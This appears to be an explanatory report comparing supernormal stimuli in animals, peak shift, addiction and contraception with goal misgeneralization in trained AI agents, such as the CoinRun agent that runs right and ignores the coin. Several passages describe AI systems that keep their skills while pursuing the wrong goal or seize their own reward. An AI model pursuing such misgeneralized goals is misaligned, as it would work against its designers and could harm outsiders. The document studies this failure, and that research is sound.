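# When evolved behaviour misfires: what supernormal stimuli, addiction and modern maladaptation suggest about AI

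## The comparison and the ideas it rests on

Behaviour that works well in the conditions that shaped it can fail when those conditions change, and biologists, psychologists and AI researchers have all described cases. Loggerhead turtle hatchlings find the sea at night by crawling towards the brighter horizon, and on built-up beaches many crawl towards the buildings instead. People have a taste for sugar and fat that helped their ancestors survive scarcity, and where both are cheap they often eat enough to damage their health. Researchers rewarded a neural network for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it kept running to the right-hand end after they moved the coin.

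Writers on AI compare such cases because they seem to share a structure. A process selects behaviour by its results in one set of conditions. This produces a heuristic, a rule of behaviour that responds to a cue (a perceptible feature such as brightness or sweetness) without computing the result it was selected for. In the original conditions, the cue and the result go together. When they no longer do, the behaviour follows the cue, which is why some birds prefer a giant plaster egg to their own.

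This kind of disorientation can be common among turtle hatchlings. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, reviewed six years of nest surveys from the Florida coast. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and at 377 of these (36 per cent) the surveyors found the tracks of at least five hatchlings heading the wrong way. About 39 per cent of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water anyway, and 6 per cent reached roads and car parks. Disorientation was more common on nights with little moonlight, perhaps because a bright moon reduces the contrast between the lamps and the horizon over the sea.

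### Natural selection and the ancestral environment

Natural selection requires only that organisms reproduce, offspring inherit features from their parents, those features vary, and some variants lead to more offspring than others. Over many generations, the more successful variants spread. Fitness is an organism's success, relative to others, in passing on its genes, whether by having descendants or by helping relatives, who share its genes, to reproduce. An adaptation is a feature that selection has built up because it raised fitness. Calling something an adaptation is therefore a claim about the past, as Symons (1990) pointed out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*.

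These past conditions are called the ancestral environment. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, define it as a statistical composite of the past surroundings that bore on a given adaptation, rather than a single place and time. The composite includes every relevant property of those surroundings, weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it mattered for fitness. It differs between adaptations, such as the eye and language, and can include any amount of variation, so long as the variation recurred.

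Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as their example. Children who spend their first years in close company tend to feel little sexual interest in each other as adults. For most of human history such children were usually siblings, so the rule "lose interest in whoever you grew up with" kept close relatives from having children together. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up in small groups from infancy and developed the same lack of interest, although they were free to marry. Tooby and Cosmides see nothing particularly adaptive in this outcome, and they think whether it raises or lowers fitness today is irrelevant to why it occurs.

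Tooby and Cosmides were arguing against the many behavioural ecologists who treated animals and people as striving to maximize fitness in their present circumstances, and who looked for the present advantage behind each behaviour. Someone working this way would ask how avoiding one's nursery companions as partners increases fitness in a kibbutz, and could always find an answer by adding enough assumptions. Tooby and Cosmides argued instead that individual organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers, a phrase that later became a slogan in AI circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, used it as the title of a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose main example is the human taste bud. A person who deliberately aimed to spread their genes would not eat a biscuit unless they were starving. People eat biscuits because the taste buds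 that led their ancestors to scarce calories still work the same way.

Selection did not produce creatures that aim at fitness directly, partly because no creature could get the information it would need. In *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) note that the effects of a choice on fitness may not appear for many generations, so every organism has to rely on imperfect proxies.

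A chess program maximizes the value of its position by executing instructions, so a system can do both. One can therefore object that an animal might also maximize its expected fitness by executing adaptations, only with expectations that are out of date. In familiar surroundings, this is hard to distinguish from executing adaptations without maximizing anything. But the chess program calculates a value for its position, while a turtle hatchling calculates nothing that stands for its number of descendants, so it has no estimate to correct when a lamp appears behind the beach.

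### Training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs the network, scores its output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that should improve the score. In reinforcement learning, the network chooses actions, as a player does in a game, and the score is a reward, a number the designers assign to certain outcomes.

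In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game, from the pixels on the screen. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and everything else earned 0. A program generated new levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a sequence of jumps, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going right therefore earned the same reward in every training level, and going right appears to have been easier to learn. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

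Reward plays roughly the same role in training as reproductive success does in evolution. It determines which tendencies get stronger, but it need not be present in the organism or model it shapes. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this with a screwdriver. The purpose of turning screws was in the designer's head, and a cross-head screwdriver won't change shape to fit a slotted screw. Similarly, once training ends and the weights are fixed, the designers could delete the reward from the program and the coin agent would play exactly as before.

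A network's training distribution is the set of situations it meets in training, together with how often each occurs. It resembles Tooby and Cosmides's composite, since both are statistical descriptions of what a system has been through. A system is off distribution when it works in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes such a change as often inevitable, because the real world contains interfering people, mechanical wear and much else that a controlled training setting leaves out. Whether a given level is off distribution depends on the network's training. When Langosco and colleagues scattered the coins at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin in the test.

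They also make the comparison with evolution themselves, observing that people are a product of selection for fitness yet care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. Food and love are simpler targets and give feedback much more often than a count of great-grandchildren would. It is disputed whether training resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to predict anything.

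### Bundles of heuristics and coherent optimizers

A creature that follows cues need not have any overall goal. This report calls an agent a heuristic bundle if its behaviour comes from many rules, each active in its own contexts. A coherent optimizer is an agent whose choices all serve one stable goal. The second idea has a standard formal version: the agent gives every state of the world $s$ a value $U(s)$, its utility, and always takes the action

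$$a^* = \arg\max_a \, \mathbb{E}[U(s) \mid a],$$

that is, the action with the highest expected utility. The function $U$ stays the same from one context to the next.

Suppose one turtle hatchling follows two rules, to crawl towards the brighter horizon and to turn away from tall dark shapes (real hatchlings use both cues). Another has one goal, to reach the water, and treats brightness as evidence of where the water is. On a dark beach backed by dunes, both leave the same tracks, and an observer could not tell them apart even after a thousand nights. Then someone builds a brightly lit hotel behind the dunes. The first hatchling crawls towards the hotel. The second starts the same way but turns round when it notices that the ground is rising and the sound of the surf is fading.

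A coherent optimizer can also have the wrong goal. A hatchling that planned every move to get closer to bright light would leave those same tracks on the dark beach. If there were a fence in front of the hotel, a hatchling that simply followed a rule would push against it until exhausted, while the planner would look for a gap. The planner would therefore be much harder to keep out of the hotel.

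It is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is following a rule or pursuing a goal. In another set of experiments with the same game, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent. This looks like a rule with nothing to switch it off, but an agent whose only goal was to be as far right as possible would also stay at the wall.

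People fall somewhere between the extremes. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts behaviours that evolution specified directly, such as growing towards light, with drives such as hunger, which an animal has to work out how to satisfy. For example, no gene specifies opening the fridge for a slice of cheese. A person can plan very well to satisfy hunger without having a single goal that hunger, friendship and curiosity all serve.

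People disagree about what kind of agent AI training will produce. In the online essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argues that a fixed utility function poorly describes animals, people and current networks, and that the same will probably be true of powerful AI systems. DragonGod draws on shard theory, which treats values as context-bound influences that reinforcement strengthens, and labels the essay low-confidence speculation. Some readers replied that it proves less than it seems to. One granted that present systems are mostly not coherent optimizers but expected somebody to build one from existing techniques, perhaps with only a clever trick or two. Another observed that agents with loose, shifting values could still build a coherent optimizer, as people may be about to do. Both replies question how long the essay's description will remain true of machines,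 and neither disputes it for animals.

### Who can lose

A misfiring heuristic does not necessarily make anyone worse off. Those it might affect are the process or person that shaped the behaviour, whose criterion the behaviour now misses; the agent itself; and outsiders, meaning everyone else.

Contraception separates the first two very clearly. In the ancestral environment, sexual desire led to children often enough that selection did not have to produce a separate desire for descendants. With contraception, people can act on sexual desire without having children. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025) reports that 874 million women use modern contraceptives, and according to UN DESA, the United Nations department that tracks population, two thirds of the world's people live where women have fewer than two children on average.

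Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested whether small families eventually leave more descendants by raising richer children. They studied some 14,000 people born in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and followed their descendants to 2009. Those from small families got better school marks, went to university more often and earned more, and most of these advantages reached their children and grandchildren, but this success did not lead to more births. Having a small family therefore reduced evolutionary fitness, though it largely benefited the people in it. Contraception can also save lives. UNFPA, the UN's population fund, estimates that the contraceptives it supplied in 2024 prevented 39,000 maternal deaths. How much of the fall in births is a misfire in the strict sense remains unsettled.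 *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists the separation of sex from reproduction as only one of several evolutionary explanations, alongside parents' growing investment in skills and knowledge.

Overeating does harm the person who overeats. Yudkowsky's essay goes step by step from wanting chocolate to getting fat, getting fewer dates and having fewer children. The last steps are a guess, but overeating damages health even if they are wrong. It mostly doesn't harm other people, apart from relatives and whoever pays for the treatment.

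Alcohol feels rewarding without the benefits that such feelings used to track, and the drinker may then drive. *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, counts 11,904 deaths in 2024 in crashes involving a driver over the agency's alcohol threshold, whether or not drink caused the crash. Of the dead, 7,247 were the impaired drivers. The other 4,657, or 39 per cent, were outsiders: 1,483 passengers of impaired drivers, 1,858 people in other vehicles, and 1,316 pedestrians, cyclists and others outside any vehicle. The same drinker on foot would mainly have endangered himself, so the harm to outsiders depends a good deal on what the misfiring agent controls.

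The coin agent missed its designers' criterion but hurt nobody. The game had no bystanders, and it is doubtful that a network of that kind has interests that could be harmed. Langosco and colleagues worry about what the same failure would do in a more capable system. An agent that loses its skills in new conditions can cause accidents, as a drunk driver does, but one that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can use them to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

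The analogy also puts people, as the designers of AI systems, in the position of natural selection. Natural selection has no welfare, so nobody is harmed when contraception defeats it. But if trained networks come to relate to their designers as humans relate to natural selection, even a misfire as benign as contraception would harm people. The central question is therefore whether misfiring behaviour mainly harms the agent or outsiders, and how far the answer from animals and people holds for trained networks.

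## Experiments with exaggerated stimuli, and models of why they work, from the 1930s

To find out which cue an animal responds to, an experimenter can build an object that has that cue and little else. Ethologists, biologists who study behaviour as a product of evolution, made this a standard method in the 1930s. Konrad Lorenz in Austria and Niko Tinbergen in the Netherlands led the field, and they and their students used painted eggs, cardboard heads and crude model fish. Many of these dummies drew a weaker response than the real thing, but some drew a stronger one. Ethologists call such artificial or exaggerated cues supernormal stimuli.

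### Finding the cue

In spring the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish, develops a red throat and belly and drives other males out of his territory. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes tests with model fish in more than 20 such territories. Males attacked crude models with a red underside much more fiercely than accurate copies without the red, which had little or no effect. A male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback responded the same way, so he cannot have learned the cue from other fish. The ornithologist David Lack found much the same in English robins, which attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

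Animals often perceive far more than they respond to. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females, and they chased Tinbergen's paper butterflies just as eagerly in any colour, so he long believed that the species was colour-blind. But when the males look for flowers, they strongly prefer yellow and blue. A female stickleback follows a red male to his nest, but once she is inside, the trembling of his snout against her body makes her lay. If an experimenter removes the male and prods her with a glass rod instead, she lays just as well. One male normally supplies both cues, and nothing in her behaviour requires her to represent him as a single animal, so in the terms used here she is a heuristic bundle, at least in courtship.

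The separate rules can work against each other. Lorenz observed that a duck will run to rescue a chick of another species when she hears its distress call, and may then kill it when she sees that its plumage has the wrong pattern. The American zoologist G. K. Noble glued black feathers to the face of a female flicker, a woodpecker in which only the male has a dark "moustache", and her own mate attacked her until Noble removed the feathers. Misplaced attacks like these can harm other animals, whereas a bird that sits on a plaster egg mainly wastes its own time.

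### Eggs, butterflies and a red rod

Otto Koehler and A. Zagarus published the earliest well-known case in 1937. The ringed plover, a small shorebird, lays pale brownish eggs with darker spots. Koehler and Zagarus offered nesting plovers eggs with other colours and markings, and the birds preferred a white egg with black spots to their own. According to Noble and Lehrman's summary of the study in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, plovers accepted spotted eggs in a variety of colours but would not incubate unspotted ones. The birds seem to have responded to the contrast between spots and background, which is stronger in black on white than on any plover's egg.

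Tinbergen gave oystercatchers, a kind of shorebird, a choice between an egg the size of their own, one the size of a herring gull's, and one twice as long as a herring gull's. They mostly chose the largest, which an oystercatcher can hardly sit on. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their normal three. No oystercatcher could lay an egg too big to incubate, so preferring the larger of two eggs probably did no harm in the ancestral environment, and there was no selection for an upper limit on size.

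Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, turned such demonstrations into measurements. According to University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, he decorated about 200 dummies, including giant and square ones, and took them with his students to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, counts twelve breeding seasons of this work between 1951 and 1974, by a group that Baerends led with Rudolf Drent. When an egg lies just outside the nest, a herring gull rolls it back in with its bill. The researchers put two dummies on the rim and recorded which one the gull retrieved first. Many gulls favour one side of the nest, so the researchers put the less attractive dummy on that side and measured how much larger the other had to be for the gull to retrieve it first. This let them express the value of a colour or shape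 as an equivalent amount of size.

Size mattered a great deal. The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger eggs, over a range from half to twice the length of a normal egg. They preferred a green background to brown, then yellow, blue and red, although brown was close to the most common colour of their own eggs. They also responded more to eggs with more, smaller and more sharply contrasting speckles. The museum's summary, that colour and dots hardly interest the gulls, is therefore too strong. The gulls clearly preferred a green dummy of normal proportions, one and a half times normal size and densely covered in dark speckles, to a real egg.

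Dummies that Baerends's group painted to imitate natural eggs were less effective than real ones, for reasons the researchers did not adequately explain, so comparisons between two dummies are more reliable than comparisons between a dummy and an egg. Experience also affected the results, because gulls that had sat on an unusual dummy later preferred to retrieve that kind, unless this conflicted with a strong preference they already had.

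Movement can be exaggerated too. Dietrich Magnus (1958) studied the silver-washed fritillary, an orange butterfly with black markings whose males pursue females in flight. He built a rotating drum with orange and dark stripes to imitate the flicker of beating wings. A real female's wings flicker around ten times a second, but the males responded more and more strongly as he sped the drum up to about 140 flashes a second, the point at which a butterfly can no longer see separate flashes. The males also preferred plain orange paper models to females with the usual markings.

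The best-known supernormal stimulus is a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip, which Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck (1950) tested on herring gull chicks. The chicks normally peck at a red patch near the tip of the parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Tinbergen and Perdeck showed chicks one model after another and counted the pecks. The rod drew about a quarter more pecks than an accurate three-dimensional model of a gull's head. The chicks responded to the rod's long, thin shape, its red colour and the sharp contrasts near its tip, though to a human it looks nothing like a gull.

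### The gull chicks re-examined

Before using the rod, Tinbergen asked whether the colour of the patch mattered. Friedrich Goethe had tested four newly hatched chicks with two stuffed gull heads, one with its red patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen thought this proved that the patch had an effect, but left open whether another colour would work as well. To find out, he presented chicks with cardboard heads that had yellow bills and patches of various colours.

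The original data from this experiment did not show that chicks prefer red, though textbooks often cite it as proof that they do. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that the chicks pecked more at the head with a black patch. Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in his procedure, because he had shown the red-patched head more often than any other, and he adjusted the numbers. According to *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, an online journal that reproduces a news report from *Nature*, he ran a second experiment in which chicks saw red and black equally often. They preferred red, and he used the result to calculate a correction factor for the first experiment. He was open about this at first, but in his books of 1951 and 1953 he presented the corrected result as though it were the raw one.

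The discrepancy came to light because Tinbergen left his papers behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate's, recalls that ten Cate acquired the data sheets and models, compared the sheets with the publications, and began discussing the differences in his lectures. Some of his students then suggested repeating the experiment.

They ran two versions of the experiment with replicas of the original heads. In the first, they followed Tinbergen's actual procedure and showed the red-patched head more often than the others. Red again did not rank first, and the chicks' interest in that head declined disproportionately as they kept seeing it. In the second, they showed every head equally often, which Tinbergen had described doing but never did. Red now ranked first, and the other heads stayed in the same order.

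The *Nature* report, which the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009) quotes, compares the original work to an anecdote that grew with each retelling. The comparison fits the publications, but Tinbergen guessed correctly about his error, and his corrected figures are reasonably close to the replication's. The preference for red that textbooks report is real, although the experiment they describe did not take place in that form. The replication tested patches on a bill, so it does not directly confirm that a red rod outdoes a head.

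Other studies found that chicks respond to more than the colour red. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, found that the chicks' colour preferences depend on how bright the colours are. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that varying the size of the spot on a dummy head, only within the range found among real parents, strongly affected how intensely chicks begged.

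### How separate features add up

A chick can respond more strongly to a rod without a head than to a head only if it does not need all the features at once. In 1940, Alfred Seitz worked out how features combine, using a cichlid, an African freshwater fish. The male fights crude dummies if they present a large flat side, are glossy silver or blue, and have bright spots. Seitz found that the intensity of the response depended on how many of these features a dummy had, not on which ones. Tinbergen called this the rule of heterogeneous summation, meaning that different kinds of stimuli add up.

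In its simplest form the rule is

$$R = m + e_1 + e_2 + e_3,$$

where $R$ is the total tendency to respond, $m$ is the animal's internal motivation and each $e$ is the contribution of one feature. The animal responds if $R$ exceeds a threshold, and more strongly the higher $R$ is. Tinbergen found the same pattern in the grayling butterfly. Males seldom chased a white model that glided smoothly. Painting it dark brought more chases, and so did making it flutter, and either improvement worked about as well as the other.

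The rule explains how two careful experimenters can reach opposite conclusions. The zoologist Leiner saw female sticklebacks mate in red light, under which a male's red belly does not stand out, and concluded that the colour had no function. Suppose the threshold for mating is 5, the female's motivation contributes 2, and the male's colour, zigzag dance and shape contribute 2 each. The total is 8 with the colour and 6 without it, so she mates either way. If her motivation is 0, the totals are 6 and 4, so she mates only when she can see the colour. Leiner's observation therefore showed only that a female can mate without seeing the colour.

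High motivation can also cause a misfire without an exaggerated cue. A captive robin mated with a dead companion, and a young corncrake raised by people tried to mate with a keeper's hand. Tinbergen's interpretation was that almost any object can trigger mating when the drive is very strong, and that one of the cues for mating is stillness, which a corpse shares with a willing female.

Some features can affect an animal's response more than others. For robins, the red breast matters more than nearly everything else. Baerends's group tested this most thoroughly, in gulls, by varying the size, shape, colour and speckling of dummy eggs in the same series. Each feature contributed to retrieval more or less independently. More of one feature can therefore make up for a lack of another, so a gull may still retrieve an egg with an unattractive shape if it is large.

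The effects of different features add together within a single response, but one object can trigger two responses at once. Herring gulls sit on egg-shaped objects, but they peck at red things in the nest and throw them out. When Tinbergen gave a gull a red wooden egg, it repeatedly began to sit down, then got up and pecked at the egg. If it stayed down long enough, it settled, because it could no longer see the colour and the egg felt right.

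### Why the strongest response can lie beyond the natural cue

Seitz's rule takes the contribution of each feature as given, so it does not explain why a larger egg should contribute more than one of exactly the right size. An explanation came from American research on learning. If an animal has learned to choose the larger of two squares for food, and is then offered that square and an even larger one, it often chooses the even larger one. It appears to have learned the relation "larger than", but Kenneth Spence (1937) argued that it need not have learned any relation.

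He supposed that reward builds up a tendency to respond to the rewarded cue, and that this tendency spreads to similar cues, more weakly the more they differ. Withholding the reward builds up a tendency not to respond, which spreads in the same way around the unrewarded cue. The animal's actual response to any cue is the first tendency minus the second. Let $x$ be the position of a cue on some scale, such as size or colour, with the rewarded cue at $x=0$ and the unrewarded one at $x=1$. If both tendencies have the shape of a bell curve and the second is half as strong as the first, then

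$$\text{net response} = e^{-x^2/2} - 0.5\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2}.$$

| Cue ($x$) | Tendency to respond | Tendency not to respond | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| −0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| −0.6 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The animal responds most strongly to a cue near $x=-0.29$, which it has never met. A bell curve is almost flat at its top, so moving from the rewarded cue to this one lowers the tendency to respond by only about 0.04. The curve for the tendency not to respond is still steep there, and the same move lowers that tendency by about 0.09. Every cue between 0 and about −0.6 draws a stronger response than the rewarded cue. Beyond that the response keeps falling, and by −2 it has almost gone.

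Harley Hanson (1959) confirmed the displaced peak in pigeons. His birds learned to peck at a disc for grain when it was lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres. Four groups also learned that a longer wavelength, different for each group, brought no grain. A control group saw only the rewarded light. Hanson then showed all the birds a range of colours without reward. The control birds pecked most at 550 nanometres, while the others pecked most at wavelengths around 540, further from the unrewarded colour. Psychologists call this peak shift. The shift was greater when the two training colours were closer together, and the equation behaves the same way over part of its range. With the unrewarded cue at $x=2$ instead of $x=1$, the peak moves only to −0.11.

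Spence's theory explains where the peak moves, but not its height. Hanson's four groups pecked more at the colour they now preferred than the control birds did at 550 nanometres. In the theory, the net response can never exceed what reward alone would have produced, because the second tendency only subtracts from it, so something else must make the peak higher.

Applying this to evolved behaviour takes a further step, because nobody trained the oystercatcher to prefer large eggs. Natural selection can replace both parts of the training. Birds that failed to retrieve their eggs lost young, and birds that gathered pebbles and other small round objects into the nest wasted effort. If most of the objects worth ignoring were smaller than an egg, birds would evolve to respond most strongly to eggs larger than normal. This history is plausible, but no one has observed it for any of these birds.

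Comparisons across species suggest that learned and evolved responses have the same kind of bias. In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the evidence on how animals, from insects and fish to birds and mammals, respond to unfamiliar stimuli, and concluded that many of the patterns are universal. Psychologists had studied peak shift and ethologists supernormal stimuli, largely as separate subjects, but Ghirlanda and Enquist reported no difference in principle between the two biases.

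A displaced peak need not be a flaw. Baddeley, Osorio and Jones, in *Generalization of color by chickens*, studied peak shift in poultry chicks that had learned to tell a rewarded colour from an unrewarded one, and modelled it as a Bayesian inference, a calculation of what the evidence makes probable. The idea is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose that two kinds of food vary in colour, that they are equally common, and that their colours follow bell curves of the same width around 0 and 1. The logarithm of the odds that an item of colour $x$ belongs to the good kind is then

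$$\log \frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)} = \tfrac{1}{2} - x.$$

An item at $x=-1$ is more likely to be good than one at $x=0$, the typical value for good food, so a chick that prefers it is guessing well. The odds that an item is good keep rising as $x$ falls, whereas in Spence's account the response fades once a cue is too unlike anything familiar. The formula holds only if every item is either good or bad food. Something at $x=-5$ is probably neither, but a chick that still followed the formula would be more confident that it was good food than it had been about anything it had eaten.

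Spence assumed a scale of similarity without explaining what makes two stimuli similar. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* describes each stimulus by the pattern of activity it causes in the sense organs and measures similarity by how far two patterns overlap. Peak shift then follows from a few simple principles, and the same framework avoids difficulties that the ethologists had with adding up stimuli. Intensity is a special case because a louder sound activates the receptors that a quieter one does, only more strongly. Animals often respond more to the louder sound even when they learned with the quieter one. Ghirlanda (2002), in *Intensity generalisation*, argues that such results are difficult to explain by similarity alone. Some exaggerated stimuli may therefore work because they excite the senses more, even without an unrewarded cue on the other side of the rewarded one.

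### Small neural networks that preferred exaggeration

In 1993 Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak asked whether a simple recognition system would develop such biases without anyone building them in. They were interested in Darwin's question of why females of many species prefer males with extravagant ornaments. Down To Earth's *Turning on the sexually fastidious female* describes their model, a small neural network that received an image of a male bird with a certain tail length. The strength of the network's output represented the female's response.

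Enquist and Arak adjusted the network by imitating natural selection. They made copies with small random changes to the weights, kept the copies that best distinguished males of the right species from other shapes, and repeated this over many generations. The right males had long tails and the wrong ones had short tails. When tested on new images, the successful networks often responded most strongly to tails longer than any used during selection, even though nothing had rewarded a preference for extra-long tails. Selection favoured weights that separated long tails from short ones, and many of those weights gave an even higher output for a tail that was longer still. Enquist and Arak called such tendencies hidden preferences. If males can also vary, those that happen to match a hidden preference get more mates, and tails grow longer over the generations.

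Some real preferences look like this. Female green tree frogs go to the males that call loudest and most often, and female guppies go to the most brightly coloured males. But loud calls and bright colours may also indicate a healthy male, in which case the female benefits from her choice. A biologist can't tell from the preference alone which explanation is right.

Dawkins and Guilford (1995), in *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?*, objected to the weight that biologists were placing on such models. They disputed the claim that hidden preferences are inevitable in recognition systems and therefore explain extravagant ornaments and symmetrical signals. A network with a handful of units has few ways to solve its task, so an animal's brain may be able to avoid biases that the network cannot. An animal can also distinguish far more than two or three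 kinds of object, and each additional kind that it must tell apart from a mate further limits the biases it can have.

Later research supports part of what Enquist and Arak found. In Ghirlanda and Enquist's review, animals whose nervous systems differ enormously in size show the same sort of bias as the networks. *How training and testing histories affect generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2007) showed that a simple network developed for other purposes also reproduced some effects of the order and range in which animals meet stimuli. These results make it likely, though not inevitable, that systems which learn or evolve to separate two classes will often respond most strongly outside the range of their experience. They do not show how much of any peacock's tail the bias accounts for. Researchers have since computed inputs that excite much larger networks far more than any natural image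 does.

### When exaggeration fails

Very large objects can frighten the animal. Baerends's gulls generally retrieved larger eggs more readily, but they also showed a weaker tendency to prefer the normal size, which his group attributed, from the birds' behaviour, to fear of the largest dummies. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells away from the nest. *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L* reports that they also removed ring-shaped dummies of very different sizes, but that very large rings scared them and disrupted the removal. In both cases, the tendency to retrieve or remove the object may have kept increasing with its size, while fear increased faster.

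The effect of some cues depends on proportion. Young thrushes stretch up and gape towards their parent's head, and Tinbergen and a colleague tested them with cardboard discs for the body and head. On a body 4 centimetres across, a 1-centimetre head was more effective than a 3-centimetre one. On an 8-centimetre body, the nestlings gaped at the larger head. Making the head bigger helps only as long as it still looks like a head next to that body. The position of a cue can matter too, as red on a stickleback's back had much less effect than red on its belly.

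Experience can replace a simple rule with a stricter one. Seitz raised a male cichlid in isolation, and it courted crude models, even a silvery ball. Males that had grown up among their own kind courted live females but none of his dummies. The isolated male and the others all fought the same simple dummies of rival males, so growing up in company had made courtship more selective without changing what provoked a fight.

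The ancestral environment may also have contained objects beyond the cue's normal range that animals benefited from rejecting. A herring gull rarely finds another bird's egg in its nest, so it has little to lose by accepting eggs indiscriminately. The Atlantic murre lays on bare, crowded cliff ledges. When the ornithologist R. A. Johnson swapped the eggs of three neighbouring murres, each bird rolled its own egg back to its original place. Garden warblers in Europe, in whose nests cuckoos lay eggs, will accept a whole clutch of another warbler's eggs, but one of them then threw out the next egg she laid herself, apparently because it did not match the rest.

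Related species can respond differently to altered eggs for no obvious reason. In 1938, Noble and Lehrman tested laughing gulls in a New Jersey colony of more than 500. They replaced a gull's nest with two identical ones side by side, put normal eggs in one and altered eggs in the other, and swapped the positions after the bird chose. The gulls chose the normal eggs in all 18 tests against plaster copies or eggs with blue, yellow or red spots. They rejected even copies that closely matched real eggs in size, colour and pattern, perhaps because of the texture. Herring gulls in a similar test showed no marked preference for normal eggs over eggs of most other colours. As Noble and Lehrman acknowledge, the laughing gulls were wild birds that had sat on eggs before, so the experiments cannot separate what the gulls had inherited from what they had learned about their own eggs.

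## Addiction as learning from a false signal, from 1954

A gull that retrieves a giant egg is responding to something it can see, but rats will also work for a reward that bypasses their senses. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner found that rats would press a lever to send a short pulse of electric current through an electrode in their own brains.

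The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds came across the effect. He was giving quarter-second electrical pulses by hand to the brain of a rat in an open enclosure, and noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one. Rats were later given levers so they could stimulate themselves. According to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, some pressed as often as 5,000 times an hour and continued for 24 hours without rest.

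The current probably imitates part of what food does. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) describes rats with electrodes in a brain region that helps control eating. Every rat that ate when the current came on also eagerly pressed a lever for more current, and the rats often pressed much more when they had gone without food. Rolls, Burton and Mora found in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward* (1980) that some of the neurons activated by rewarding stimulation in monkeys also respond when a hungry monkey gets food.

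Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, gave hungry rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved. The short session made the choice harsher than it would have been with food available all day, but the rats could still have fed themselves. They harmed only themselves, though writers on AI later saw their behaviour as a warning about systems that seize their own reward.

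### A false signal of a benefit

Drugs act on the same brain systems chemically. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, notes that every drug that people or animals reliably give themselves resembles, in some way, a substance the brain already uses. Heroin activates receptors for the brain's own opioids. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, a chemical messenger central to learning from reward, and nicotine activates receptors for another messenger, acetylcholine.

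Nesse and Berridge (1997), in *Psychoactive drug use in evolutionary perspective*, argue that pleasure and desire evolved because they usually accompanied things that raised fitness, such as food, sex and company. A drug that produces these feelings directly gives "a false signal of a fitness benefit". Drugs that block unpleasant emotions carry a different risk, because anxiety and pain are often useful defences. Nesse and Berridge still think blocking them is often safe, for several reasons.

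Nesse and Berridge's argument depends on drugs being new, since many generations of exposure should have led to some resistance. Other researchers reply that people have always eaten plants containing nerve poisons, and have liver enzymes that break such chemicals down. But Nesse and Berridge were writing about pure drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injected heroin, and a long history of chewing leaves would not have prepared people for these.

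The false signal also acts on two mechanisms, "wanting" a reward, in the sense of being drawn to seek it, and "liking" it. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson concluded that these are separate after watching rats' faces, which show recognizable expressions of pleasure and disgust, while altering the rats' brain chemistry. Changes in dopamine affected how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but not the expressions, which did change when opioid signals were altered. Studies of electrical stimulation in human patients also support the distinction, because the stimulation that people repeated most was not always what they found most pleasant. A drug that acts on wanting can therefore keep someone taking it long after the pleasure has gone.

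### Learning from surprise

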